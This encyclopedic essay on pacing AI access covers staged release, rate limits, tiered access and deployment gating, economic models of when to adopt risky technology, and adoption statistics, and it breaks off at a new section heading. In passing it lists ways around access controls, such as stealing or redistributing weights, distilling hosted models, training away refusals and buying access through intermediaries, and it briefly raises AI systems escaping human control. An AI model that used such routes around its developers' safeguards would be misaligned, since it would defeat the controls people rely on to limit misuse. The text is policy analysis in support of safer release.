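# Slowing the spread of AI capabilities through staged access, rate limits and controlled release

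## What it means to pace access to AI

Pacing access to artificial intelligence (AI) means deliberately giving different people access to a finished model at different times. The developer may hold the model back for some months, release it to a chosen group first, cap how much each customer can do with it, or open it in one country before another. The usual reason is that the same capability can be used to help or to harm. For example, if a model can find security holes in a hospital's software, early access lets the hospital's technicians find them before an extortionist does. Developers have used such measures since 2019, and governments have recently begun to impose them.

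### How a model reaches the public

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, divides the making of a model into stages. Developers first gather and clean enormous amounts of text, images and other material. They then pre-train the model on this data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine how the model turns a request into an answer. In post-training, developers adjust the weights further, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. Finally, they build the model into a usable system, with a chat window, web access and filters against harmful requests. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built around the model GPT-5. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of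 millions of dollars, so few organisations can do it.

Pacing begins once all this work is over. The company now has a file of weights, and what it does with the file settles most of what it can do later. It may keep the file on its own servers and let people reach the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), a channel by which one program sends requests to another. That makes it a hosted model. Or the company may let anyone download the file, run it on their own machines and alter it, which makes it an open-weight model. ("Open source" is a stricter label, since most developers who publish weights keep the training data and code to themselves.)

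Hosted and open-weight releases both vary in how open they are. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels from fully closed to fully open, and Bengio and colleagues use seven. A hosted model may accept only typed questions in an app. Its maker may also let other companies build products on it through the API, or fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. An open-weight model may carry licence restrictions, or it may come with its code and data and no restrictions. Solaiman argued that more open systems are easier for outsiders to audit and study, but that their makers have less control over the risks.

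Pacing access depends mainly on whether a model is hosted or downloadable. The provider of a hosted model can repair a fault for every user at once, close a single account, or take the model offline. Nobody can recall published weights. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove copies, which deters casual users, but as Bengio and colleagues point out, anyone who kept a copy can post it again. Users can also ignore the developer's updates and train away the model's refusals. Sending the weights only to selected people is a weak compromise because, as Solaiman noted, recipients can pass them on undetected, though the restriction still deters some sharing. Such a plan can fail quickly. In 2022, the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its maker, Stability AI, first offered a hosted version.

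Capabilities can still spread from a hosted model. Thieves can steal its weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025. A competitor can also distil the model by training another model on its answers. Hosting has drawbacks for honest users too. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, an economic model of release decisions, Commey (2026) notes that hosting exposes users' prompts to the provider and can exclude people through cost or eligibility rules.

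### The tools

The simplest tool is the rate limit, a cap on how many requests or how much text one account may process in a given time. It does not change the model itself. The provider can raise or lower the cap by changing a setting, but only while requests run through servers it controls, which is why Solaiman counted rate limiting among the controls that API access makes easier to enforce. A cap hinders someone who wants the model to search ten thousand programs for flaws, but it hardly affects someone who needs a single dangerous answer.

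A country-by-country rollout restricts use by location. The provider opens its service in some countries first, or refuses accounts from others, and can add or drop countries later. Governments can also make this choice instead of the provider. In a 2024 report on models with widely available weights, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) listed export controls on such weights as an option for the US government. Intermediaries are the weak point for hosted models, and Commey lists buying access through them among the ordinary ways around a restriction. For published weights, country restrictions do little once a copy is on a public server anywhere.

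Tiered access sorts users by who they are and what they need, and gives them different models, safeguards or permissions. *Asymmetry by Design*, a 2025 proposal from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), applies the idea to cyber security under the name "differential access". Developers would promote low-risk capabilities widely, control the distribution of medium-risk ones while giving certain defenders priority, and deny access to the riskiest by default. Two companies had put versions of this into practice by 2026. According to an essay that year in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, Anthropic limited access to a small group, while OpenAI gave qualifying defenders graded access to its model GPT-5.4-Cyber and argued for wider distribution with graduated safeguards. As long as a model stays hosted, the provider can move a user to a lower tier or remove their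 access.

Deployment gating is similar to tiered access and often combined with it. It makes a release wait on a condition such as a safety test, a safeguard or an official approval. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Developers mostly write these conditions themselves. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks for doing so in 2025, nearly all of them voluntary. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that the best-known schemes for graded release all leave the decision with the developer, and proposes that regulators run the tiers instead. If a later test goes badly, the provider of a hosted model can withdraw access, but open weights cannot be recalled once they are released.

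Finally, staged release restricts when people get access. A developer releases weaker versions before the full one, or the same model to widening groups, and leaves time between the steps to watch what happens. Here too the developer normally decides, though NTIA considered a government mandate. A summary of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin lists phased access, starting with registered API users, among the code's examples of safety measures. How far a developer can reverse a stage depends on which kind of staged release it uses, and the meaning of the term has changed over time.

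### How "staged release" changed its meaning

OpenAI used the phrase "staged release" for GPT-2, a language model whose weights it published in four sizes over nine months of 2019, from 124 million parameters up to 1.5 billion. Zach Stein-Perlman's post *Staged release* describes the original meaning as releasing a less powerful version first, using the interval to notice problems, and then fixing them or letting them inform the full release. OpenAI could not withdraw a model's weights once it had published them, so it could only decide whether and when to release the larger models.

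Most of the leading models that followed were hosted. Stein-Perlman writes that staged release has no precise definition for hosted models, but roughly means releasing narrowly at first. A company might offer a weaker version before the full one, admit only a few users, or leave out functions such as fine-tuning and plugins. In 2019 the stages were successively larger models. Now the provider may instead add users or functions, and it can reverse a step. Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) had already given a reason to host models. The developer keeps users at arm's length from the system, so they can use its safe capabilities but can't modify it to escape the restrictions.

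The older sense is still sometimes used. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) treats the two senses as separate measures. In one, the developer opens an API to trusted partners or the public, studies the model, and publishes the weights if confident that the systemic risk is minimal. In the other, the provider keeps the model hosted and gives access to a small set of businesses before a wider one, so that it can update or switch off every instance if something goes wrong. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) describes another sequence, from research papers to an API to the weights. These plans carry very different risks, because those that end in published weights delay an irreversible step that a provider who keeps the model hosted never has to take.

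Stein-Perlman doubts that staging does much in ordinary circumstances. He argues that few releases advance the frontier by a large margin, and that small advances have little need to be introduced gradually. If a company also tests thoroughly for dangerous abilities, leaves a safety margin, and monitors for misuse, staging seems unnecessary. But his impression was that no company was yet doing all of those things very well, and he thought staging would matter more once a fairly small advance could enable catastrophic misuse. He tentatively asked developers to release frontier models first without fine-tuning or powerful scaffolding (software that lets a model plan and act over many steps), or else to give fuller access only to users they trust or can monitor closely. A commenter on the post agreed that a model which does little more than its predecessors needs no staging, but only if wider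 testing would reveal no unpatched weaknesses. The commenter also thought rate limits and monitoring could keep users from some kinds of scaffolding for a while.

The argument about small jumps has some merit, but it depended on models having shown no warning signs of dangerous capability. That premise had weakened by 2025, when companies could not rule out that their models could help novices make weapons. Near a threshold, whether a jump in capability crosses it matters more than the size of the jump.

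### Development, diffusion and adoption

"Pacing" also has a different and currently more prominent use. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slowing the rate at which companies improve their models' capabilities. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) recounts that Anthropic, which Amodei runs, has since adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help improve the next one, and has delayed pre-training its own next model by at least six weeks. Those steps slow development without taking existing models away from anyone. Conversely, a company can withhold a model from the public for a year while its own staff use it every day to build the successor.

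Restrictions on access affect capability diffusion, the spread of the ability to do a particular task with AI to more people and organisations. The effect can differ by task. Commey points out that a rival model can be an adequate substitute for finding software vulnerabilities but not for carrying out a whole intrusion unaided, so a restriction may delay the second ability without delaying the first. A restriction also delays only those who have no other way to get the ability, so holding back one company's model does not slow diffusion much if people can download an equivalent.

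Adoption is the actual use of AI by people who already have access. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products and deciding to use them. They argue that each moves at its own speed and that the large economic effects will take decades. (They use "diffusion" for the spread of applications through the economy, which is closer to adoption as defined here.) Restricting access can prevent adoption, but lifting the restriction does not by itself bring it about. An understaffed water utility, for example, could have an AI model's weights for a year and get no use from them. Commey's model accounts for this with a lag between the release of the weights and the day a given group can use them effectively.

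### Delays that nobody planned as a precaution

Many slow releases are only partly motivated by safety, or not at all. A company short of chips may admit customers gradually because it cannot serve them all. A privacy dispute can keep a product out of a country regardless of what the product can do. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager attribute the gating of recent frontier models to a mixture of commercial concerns and worries about misuse. Running costs also limit who can use a model. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* puts the cost of running Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model at the centre of the 2026 restrictions, at roughly 25 times that of smaller models. This is expensive for a defender with many systems to protect.

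Outsiders can't easily tell the motives for a delay apart, and companies have reason to present a shortage as prudence. One useful test is what would end the delay. It was caused by a shortage of computing power if a new data centre would end it, and was deliberate pacing if finishing a round of security repairs would. In Commey's simple model of the mixed case, a private laboratory maximises its profit minus the share of the harm it bears itself, while a social planner would count all of the harm. The laboratory may therefore stop waiting sooner than the planner would, and sooner still if a competitor's launch makes waiting more expensive. An accidental delay holds back the people it excludes just as a planned one does, but without any plan for using the time.

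### What to ask of a delay

The value of a delay depends on how long it lasted, what ended it, whom it excluded, and what protective work people did in the meantime. If a developer opens its model to everyone in month nine but a comparable one has been free to download since month four, the delay in diffusion ended in month four. Solaiman found no standard length for a staged release and estimated that substantial research on a system's social effects takes many weeks, months or sometimes years, so a two-week pause may be too short for the work that justified it.

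If a leak or a rival's launch ends the period of restricted access, the developer never really controlled the timetable it announced. The people shut out during that period are also not always the dangerous ones. A state agency or a rich criminal group can steal weights, distil a hosted model or buy access through a middleman, while a volunteer who maintains widely used software usually can do none of these.

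An adaptation buffer is the time between clear warning of a capability and its wide availability, in which defences can be built. Whether a delay becomes one depends on the work done during it. Giving defenders a model early does not itself protect anyone. According to Commey, early access is useful only if the recipients have their protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. The Lawfare essay found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had offered a concrete strategy for turning access into defensive capacity at the organisations that need it most.

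## When a delay in access could be worth its cost

Restricting access to a model immediately keeps it from people who would have used it well. But it can also give others time to prepare for misuse or to find out whether a suspected danger is real. How much time it gives depends largely on how soon somebody else can build an equivalent model.

### Why restrictions run out

Developers pay less each year to train a model of a given quality. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) attribute this to cheaper computation and more efficient algorithms. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They cite estimates that the performance per dollar of machine-learning chips doubled about every two years, and that the computation needed for a given result in image classification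 halved every nine months. If both rates held for a dangerous capability, the cost of reproducing it would fall about 3.6-fold a year. After three years, a rival could match a $100 million model for roughly $2.2 million.

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of efficiency gains. The access effect is that more people and organisations can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that everyone gets a better model for the same money. They follow a hypothetical "Capability X" through three groups: large investors in computing power, companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or small research teams. The large investors reach it first. Efficiency gains then bring it within reach of the companies and eventually the individuals, but by then the large investors have better models.

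The access effect operates even if no weights are stolen or published, so hosting an AI model can delay diffusion only until somebody else trains an equivalent. The theoretical model behind this effect is simplified because it holds each group's spending constant. In practice, the largest developers have raised their spending faster than everyone else, which widens their lead, and they may widen it further by keeping their best efficiency techniques to themselves.

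The performance effect could help defenders, since the leading developers should always have stronger models than most attackers. Pilz and colleagues list several reasons why this may not be enough. Some tasks have a ceiling beyond which a better model is no more useful, so those with weaker models catch up. In some fields, attack is easier than defence. For example, a very good model of proteins may not readily find a cure for a toxin designed with a slightly worse one. Companies may also have little incentive to build defences, and a defensive system may need legal permission to work inside sensitive networks.

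### Nonproliferation or preparation

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue for keeping the most dangerous capabilities away from rogue actors entirely. They fear that capable AI hackers and virologists would make it much easier for terrorists to cause a catastrophe, and they expect attackers to have the advantage in some fields. Operators of critical infrastructure, for example, are often slow to install software fixes, so a flaw can remain exploitable long after it is found. A mistaken release of model weights also cannot be undone. They propose tracking advanced chips, guarding the weights of dangerous models against theft, and building safeguards into the models, with identity checks for customers who want risky functions. None of these barriers has to be perfect, because several imperfect ones together still make an attack harder.

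In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, a reply to this paper, AI policy researcher Helen Toner accepts most of its premises. She agrees that advanced models could make attacks on infrastructure or with novel pathogens much easier, that some people will attempt them, and that one success could kill thousands or millions. But she rejects the conclusion that only a strict and indefinite ban on wide access can manage the risk.

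Her objection depends on the difference between frontier targets and fixed-capability targets. Knowing who is building the most advanced systems is a frontier target. A government can do this by watching a few enormous computing clusters, because the best model of the day always needs one. Stopping novices from engineering smallpox is a fixed-capability target, and the resources needed to reach a fixed level of capability keep shrinking. Toner writes that a task that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

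She compares this with an imaginary world in which the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon keeps falling. At first, inspectors would only need to watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on AI would likewise become more invasive as they became less effective.

Toner proposes that governments use the adaptation buffer, the time between warning and wide availability, to prepare. She thinks many supporters of open models stop at the conclusion that governments should do nothing. Governments could help infrastructure operators rework their security, or pay for defensive software built on the best models. They could also stockpile protective equipment and screen orders for synthetic DNA to guard against biological attacks. She offers these as sketches and says she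 is not an expert in either field. *The Deferral Trap*, from CPPPE, a centre at the University of Maryland, similarly describes Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as a way to let defenders get ahead before others had equivalent models.

Developers can lengthen the buffer by postponing wide availability, for example by keeping new frontier models private while open equivalents lag by months or years. Toner supports "limited, targeted" nonproliferation of this kind. Researchers can also lengthen it by forecasting capabilities better, which gives earlier warning. Her example is uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a biological weapon. OpenAI had reported that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun.

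She acknowledges that adaptation could fail. If AI advances very fast, several new threats may arrive within a few years, alongside economic and political turmoil, and she doubts that society would cope. Somebody may also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, or infrastructure operators may prove too hard to reform in time. Her argument covers only misuse by people. She is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control, because nobody has experience of that problem.

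The two camps disagree less in practice than their slogans suggest. Toner finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want to delay open releases by a year or two, which she also favours. The remaining dispute is over capabilities against which no defence can be ready in time. Hendrycks and colleagues have a good reason to restrict such capabilities for as long as possible, and Pilz and colleagues agree that governments may have to limit the spread of models that strongly favour attack. But restricting a capability does not stop the cost of reproducing it from falling, so a long restriction may fail even when it is the best available choice.

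### Using the time

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes more systematically what preparation could involve. It traces a harm through five steps: somebody develops a capability, the capability spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and that harm has a wider impact. Pacing access acts on the spread of the capability, while adaptation takes that spread as given and acts on the later steps.

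Adaptive measures fall into three types, depending on the step they interrupt. Avoidance makes dangerous use harder or less attractive, defence stops a dangerous use from causing the initial harm, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. Suppose a terrorist group uses AI to attack a power grid. International agreements on prosecuting such groups are a form of avoidance, because they might deter the attempt. Finding and patching flaws in the grid's software is defence. Backup generators in hospitals and drills for restarting the grid are remedies.

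This classification helps in judging a delay because some measures take much longer than others. A software company may patch a flaw in days, while an extradition treaty or a spare transformer can take years. A short delay may therefore allow useful work on one step and almost none on another. Remedies can also protect against attacks that nobody foresaw in detail. A hospital's generator, for example, works whatever caused the power cut.

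Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeated cycle in which people identify a risk, choose responses, carry them out and check whether they worked. They use "resilience" for a society's capacity to keep doing this. Adaptation takes more than knowledge of a risk. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Organisations also need money, staff and a way to agree on who does what. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release because it leaves more time to adapt.

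An example with invented numbers shows how the length of a delay interacts with the time needed to build defences. Suppose a capability causes 10 units of harm for every month it is widely available before defences are ready. Building the defences takes 9 months. Restricting the model means losing 3 units of benefit a month, and an open-weight equivalent will appear after 6 months whatever the developer does.

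| Choice | Cost of restriction | Harm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No restriction, defensive work starts at once | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| 6 months' restriction, work starts at once | 18 | 30 | 48 |
| 9 months' restriction, work starts at once | 27 | 30 | 57 |
| 6 months' restriction, work starts in month 6 | 18 | 90 | 108 |
| 6 months' restriction, work starts 3 months before month 0 | 18 | 0 | 18 |

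Six months of restriction prevent 60 units of harm at a cost of 18, a net gain of 42. Another three months would add 9 to the cost and prevent no further harm, because attackers can already use the open model. If defensive work begins only when that model appears, the restriction delays the 90 units of harm without reducing them, still at a cost of 18. With these numbers, the work must begin within about 4.2 months of the start of the restriction for the restriction to be worth its cost.

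In the last row, an early forecast removes the remaining 30 units of harm without a longer restriction, which is why Toner's two ways of lengthening the buffer work well together. The benefit also depends on who gets early access. If the restriction kept the model from the defenders and stretched their work from 9 months to 15, the harm would return to 90 and the benefit would disappear.

### When nobody knows whether the harm is real

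The example assumes that the harm is certain and its size known. Often neither is true, and a delay may then be useful because people learn something while they wait. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, analyse this with a model in which each of an economy's many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a "disaster". If it does, some of the sectors that switched will be unable to switch back.

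Let μ be the probability, as judged today, that the technology is of the disastrous kind. If it is, the disaster arrives at an average rate of λ per year. Each year without a disaster is mildly good news, and the judged probability changes according to

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

The minus sign means that μ falls as long as no disaster occurs. The paper's illustrative values are a 20% initial probability and an average wait of 20 years for any disaster (λ = 0.05). With these values, μ falls to about 13% after ten years without a disaster and 8% after twenty.

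A planner acting for society then decides when each sector should switch. In slightly simplified notation, let M be the quality of the old technology and N that of the new one, growing at rates m and n. A sector produces M with the old technology and αN with the new. After a disaster, a sector still using the new technology also causes damage of δN. The chance of being unable to switch back is η, and ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future. When damage is at least as large as output (δ ≥ α), a sector should switch only if

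αN − M > μλη × [M/(ρ − m) + (δ − α)N/(ρ − n)]

The left side is the extra output from switching now. The right side is the expected loss from being trapped: the chance that a disaster arrives and the sector cannot leave, multiplied by the old technology's lost output and the net damage from then on. As μ falls and the new technology pulls ahead, the condition becomes easier to meet. If the sectors differ only in their potential damage, those with δ below a threshold L should have switched, where

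L = α + (ρ − n) × [(α − M/N)/(μλη) − (M/N)/(ρ − m)]

The safest sectors adopt first and the most dangerous last. Adoption typically starts slowly and accelerates once society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming. In the paper's main illustration, the old and new technologies start out equally good, damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors that switch would be unable to switch back. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%.

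Acemoglu and Lensman explain that a better technology should spread more slowly because it does more damage when people misuse it, and because a short wait gives up little compared with the gains still to come when growth is fast. This result holds only when the potential damage is large. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster growth speeds up optimal adoption.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, as in Commey's, private firms move too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on use can correct this if the regulator knows enough about each sector. A simpler policy, which they call a regulatory sandbox, lets low-risk sectors decide for themselves whether to use the technology and bars high-risk sectors from using it until a set date. This policy is close to tiered access by purpose, and they prove that some version of it is better than leaving firms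 alone.

The model supports caution, but it does not directly support the kind of delay Toner has in mind. In the model, waiting provides information but does not reduce the damage if disaster comes. The planner also faces no rival who might release an equivalent system after six months, so the model's decades-long waits don't show how long a company can hold back an AI model.

The model's account of learning is even more doubtful. With 2.6% growth, the threshold equation implies that no sector should adopt the technology for about the first 18 years. Over that period μ falls from 20% to about 9%, even though nobody is using the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that learning does not depend on adoption, partly for simplicity and partly because people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread use. They acknowledge that society might learn from early adoption, which could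 justify trying the technology in a few sectors.

### If people learn only from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes this assumption and gets nearly the opposite advice. His model has two periods. In the first, the planner chooses a level of adoption x between 0 and 1. If the technology is harmful, the harm comes to light with probability x, so full adoption is certain to reveal it and zero adoption reveals nothing. After a first period without bad news, the probability of harm becomes

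μ(1 − x) / [μ(1 − x) + 1 − μ]

Gans calls this "learning by doing." He calls the process in Acemoglu and Lensman's model "lab learning." For lab learning, he replaces x with a constant, so nobody needs to adopt the technology to find out whether it is harmful.

Let b be the benefit of full adoption in one period and d the larger damage if the technology is harmful. Without any learning, the planner should adopt only if b is greater than μd. Now suppose that harm shows only in use and that adoption can be reversed. Full adoption in the first period has an expected value of

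b − μd + β(1 − μ)b

where β discounts the second period. The last term is the value of being able to continue if the technology proves safe. Full adoption is worthwhile when μ is below (1 + β)b/(d + βb), which is a more generous limit than b/d. (The January 2024 version prints a minus sign in that denominator, but the payoff gives a plus.) With a benefit of 1, a damage of 4 and β at 0.9, the limit on μ rises from 25% to about 39%. A planner who puts the probability of harm at 26% should go ahead, accepting a small expected loss now in order to find out.

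Matters are less simple when adoption cannot be reversed. If the planner will adopt fully after a first period without bad news, the expected payoff is

(x + β)(b − μd) + βμx(1 − x)(d − b)

The second part is the value of learning from partial use. It is zero when x is 0, because nobody learns anything, and when x is 1, because nobody can act on what they learn. With the same numbers, a planner who puts the probability of harm at 20% would adopt fully if learning were impossible, but should limit first-period adoption to about 69% when learning is possible. For a planner who puts the probability at 26%, the possibility of learning raises the best level of first-period adoption from zero to about 47%.

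Gans summarises how first-period adoption differs between a planner who can learn and one who cannot. An optimist here is a planner who expects a net benefit even without learning.

| How harm comes to light | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption cannot be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist |
| Without use | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

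The disagreement therefore depends mainly on whether evidence of harm can emerge without wide use. Reversibility matters too, since Gans also recommends some restraint to an optimist who could not undo the decision. But if harm shows only in use, people learn nothing about it during a complete delay and lose the benefits in the meantime.

Whether a delay is worth its cost depends on the type of harm. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary in Economic Policy, lists the costs of misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment. Gans adds that laboratory tests can detect a product's direct effects but not how a whole society will adjust to it. He accepts that testing before release works for medicines and many physical products, where test conditions resemble those in use. A model's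 ability to find software flaws also seems testable before release, because a developer can run the model on real programs and count the flaws it finds without giving the public access. It is harder to test in advance how many criminals will exploit those flaws, and how fast.

When harms appear only in use and adoption is reversible, Gans finds that measures to limit the damage weaken his case for adopting early to learn, because there is less to gain from discovering a harm that people can already contain. His model has a single planner and leaves out competing firms. It also leaves out countries learning from each other's experience, although he notes that this happens and tempts each country to let others experiment first.

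Staged release falls between the two models because it allows some use before wide release. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) preferred small-scale experiments to a pause, so that people could identify harms while they could still limit the damage. The value of such experiments depends on who takes part. In his model, a trial with a tenth of the eventual adoption has a tenth of the chance of exposing a harm, but real trials do not choose users at random. Vetted security engineers may quickly show what an AI model can do to a hospital's software, but will reveal little about how students or extortionists would use it.

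## How fast AI use spreads once access is open

A restriction can delay only the use that would have happened without it, so estimating how long it delays use requires knowing how quickly people take up AI when access is open. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are the best case to study, because almost anyone with an internet connection has been able to try one since late 2022. The exceptions are countries that ban them and periods when providers run short of computing power.

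### Use around the world

Microsoft publishes the broadest regular count, the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) bases this estimate on anonymised usage data from the company's own software, adjusted for device market share, internet access and population. By this measure, 15.1% of the world's working-age people used generative AI in the first half of 2025 and 17.8% in the first quarter of 2026. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), gives Microsoft's figure for the second quarter as 18.8%. At the average pace since the first half of 2025, use would take more than nine years to reach half of the working-age population, though new technologies seldom spread at a constant rate.

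AI adoption varies widely by country. In the first quarter of 2026, it was 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates, 63.4% in Singapore and 31.3% in the United States, which ranked 21st. It was 27.5% across the richer countries of the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South. Microsoft describes adoption as growing more than twice as fast in the North, which is true in percentage points. Relative to its starting level in each region, adoption grew almost equally between early 2025 and mid-2026, by 26% in the North and 24% in the South.

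Internet access explains part of the difference, since about 90% of people in the North are online, compared with 66% in the South. But among those online, about 31% used AI in the North and 23% in the South. On a rough calculation, giving the South the North's internet access would close a little under half of the gap in AI use. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists further obstacles, including unreliable electricity, missing skills, weak management and weak institutions, all of which would remain if a developer opened its model to more users.

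Microsoft's measure also leaves out AI features inside other software, covering only selected websites and apps, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026). Coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China, and some countries without enough data are given a regional average.

### Why American figures run from 18% to 78%

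Estimates of AI use in the United States differ widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compares three surveys from late 2025. Respondents are businesses in the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, individuals in the Real-Time Population Survey, and senior executives in the Survey of Business Uncertainty. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, adds a version of the Census Bureau survey that weights each firm by its number of employees.

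| Data | Date | What counted as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey, about 20,000 responses per round | December 2025 | The firm uses AI in any business function | 18% of firms |
| The same survey, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | The firm uses AI in any business function | Firms with 32% of employees |
| Real-Time Population Survey | November 2025 | The person uses generative AI for work | 41% of the workforce |
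| Survey of Business Uncertainty | November 2025 | The firm uses language models | Firms with 54% of employees |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | November 2025 | The firm uses any AI | Firms with 78% of employees |

Allen attributes most of the difference between survey estimates to whom each survey counts. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but employ only about 27% of workers, and the largest firms use AI most. A survey that weights all firms equally will therefore produce a low figure. In a survey weighted by employment, one team's use of AI can add thousands of colleagues to the total.

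Weighting by employment explains only part of the gap. When Census Bureau researchers weighted their survey this way, the reported rate of AI use rose from 18% to 32%, less than a quarter of the way to 78%. Differences in question wording and in who responded must account for much of the rest. Until November 2025, the bureau asked whether a business had used AI in "producing goods or services" in the last two weeks, and the rate rose from about 5.7% to 9.6% in the year to September 2025. The bureau then asked about use in any business function, and the rate was soon about 18%. In manufacturing, the reported rate rose by 159% between the old and new versions of the question.

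Respondents may also have different knowledge or incentives. Allen suggests that executives may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency, while people who answer the Census survey may still think that only substantial use counts. The Census working paper found that firms where workers used AI in their tasks accounted for 41% of employees. Yet in the population survey, 41% of all workers said they used it themselves. Both figures could be right only if nearly everyone at those firms used AI, so either firms overlook some of their staff's use or workers overstate it.

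AI use is still rising in the slower official series. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports a rate of between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026. TechInformed, citing a July 2026 working paper from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, reports that just over 21% of businesses used AI in the second quarter.

### How much they use it

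Counts of AI users include both a person who once asked an assistant for a recipe and a programmer who runs ten AI agents all day. In the population survey Allen cites, 41% of American workers used generative AI for work, but only 12% had used it every day of the previous week. Executives also reported modest use in the Survey of Business Uncertainty, where about 35% typically used AI for up to an hour a week and 29% for one to five hours.

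Use inside firms is narrow too. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two thirds used it only to help people with their work, not to replace any of it, and 2% of firms reported cutting jobs because of it. Adoption is much higher in industries that handle information. About a third of professional services firms and 30% of financial firms used AI in late 2025. The rate was 50% to 60% among the largest firms in these industries and the information sector.

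The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of studies of how people use Claude, gives a closer view of keen users. Its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) linked survey answers from about 9,700 people to samples of their sessions in May and June. Respondents estimated what share of their work AI could do entirely on its own now, and what share it could do in a year. Nearly six in ten chose a higher band for the following year, and more than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks by then. The respondents were not typical workers, since about 30% had computing and mathematical jobs, which make up 4% of American jobs, and Anthropic excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions. The index is therefore good evidence of what people do once they have taken up AI, but not of how many have done so.

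Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that people who had used Claude for longer attempted more valuable tasks and more often got a successful answer. Anthropic attributes this to habits and strategies that users learn over time. Some of the difference may be due to selection, since people who get poor results are more likely to stop using Claude. To the extent that learning explains the difference, users still need practice after access opens.

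### The case that organisations set the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor offer the best-known explanation for why people's use of AI lags behind what it can do. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they group AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed economies only as fast as people could reorganise their work around them. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little at first. The big gains came decades later, after they had redesigned the factory floor, retrained workers and changed how they managed production. If AI follows the same course, companies will gain little from a better model until they reorganise their work around it.

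They restated the argument with a third author in November 2026, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They accept that capabilities will keep improving quickly and call AI transformative, but still expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit how quickly it has effects. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks, so more promising molecules would only lengthen the queue for trials. They want people to ask next whether testing could be made faster, and they criticise both those who ignore such bottlenecks and those who treat them as permanent.

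Anthropic is a useful test because its staff have early access to capable models and every encouragement to use them. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Staff could not keep up with the output. Even non-technical employees would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Human attention had become the bottleneck, and employees began building tools to monitor the agents' work. This supports Kapoor and colleagues, but Anthropic also produced more code per person and closed more sales per representative, so an organisation that wants to change can benefit substantially from AI within months.

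### The case that this time is faster

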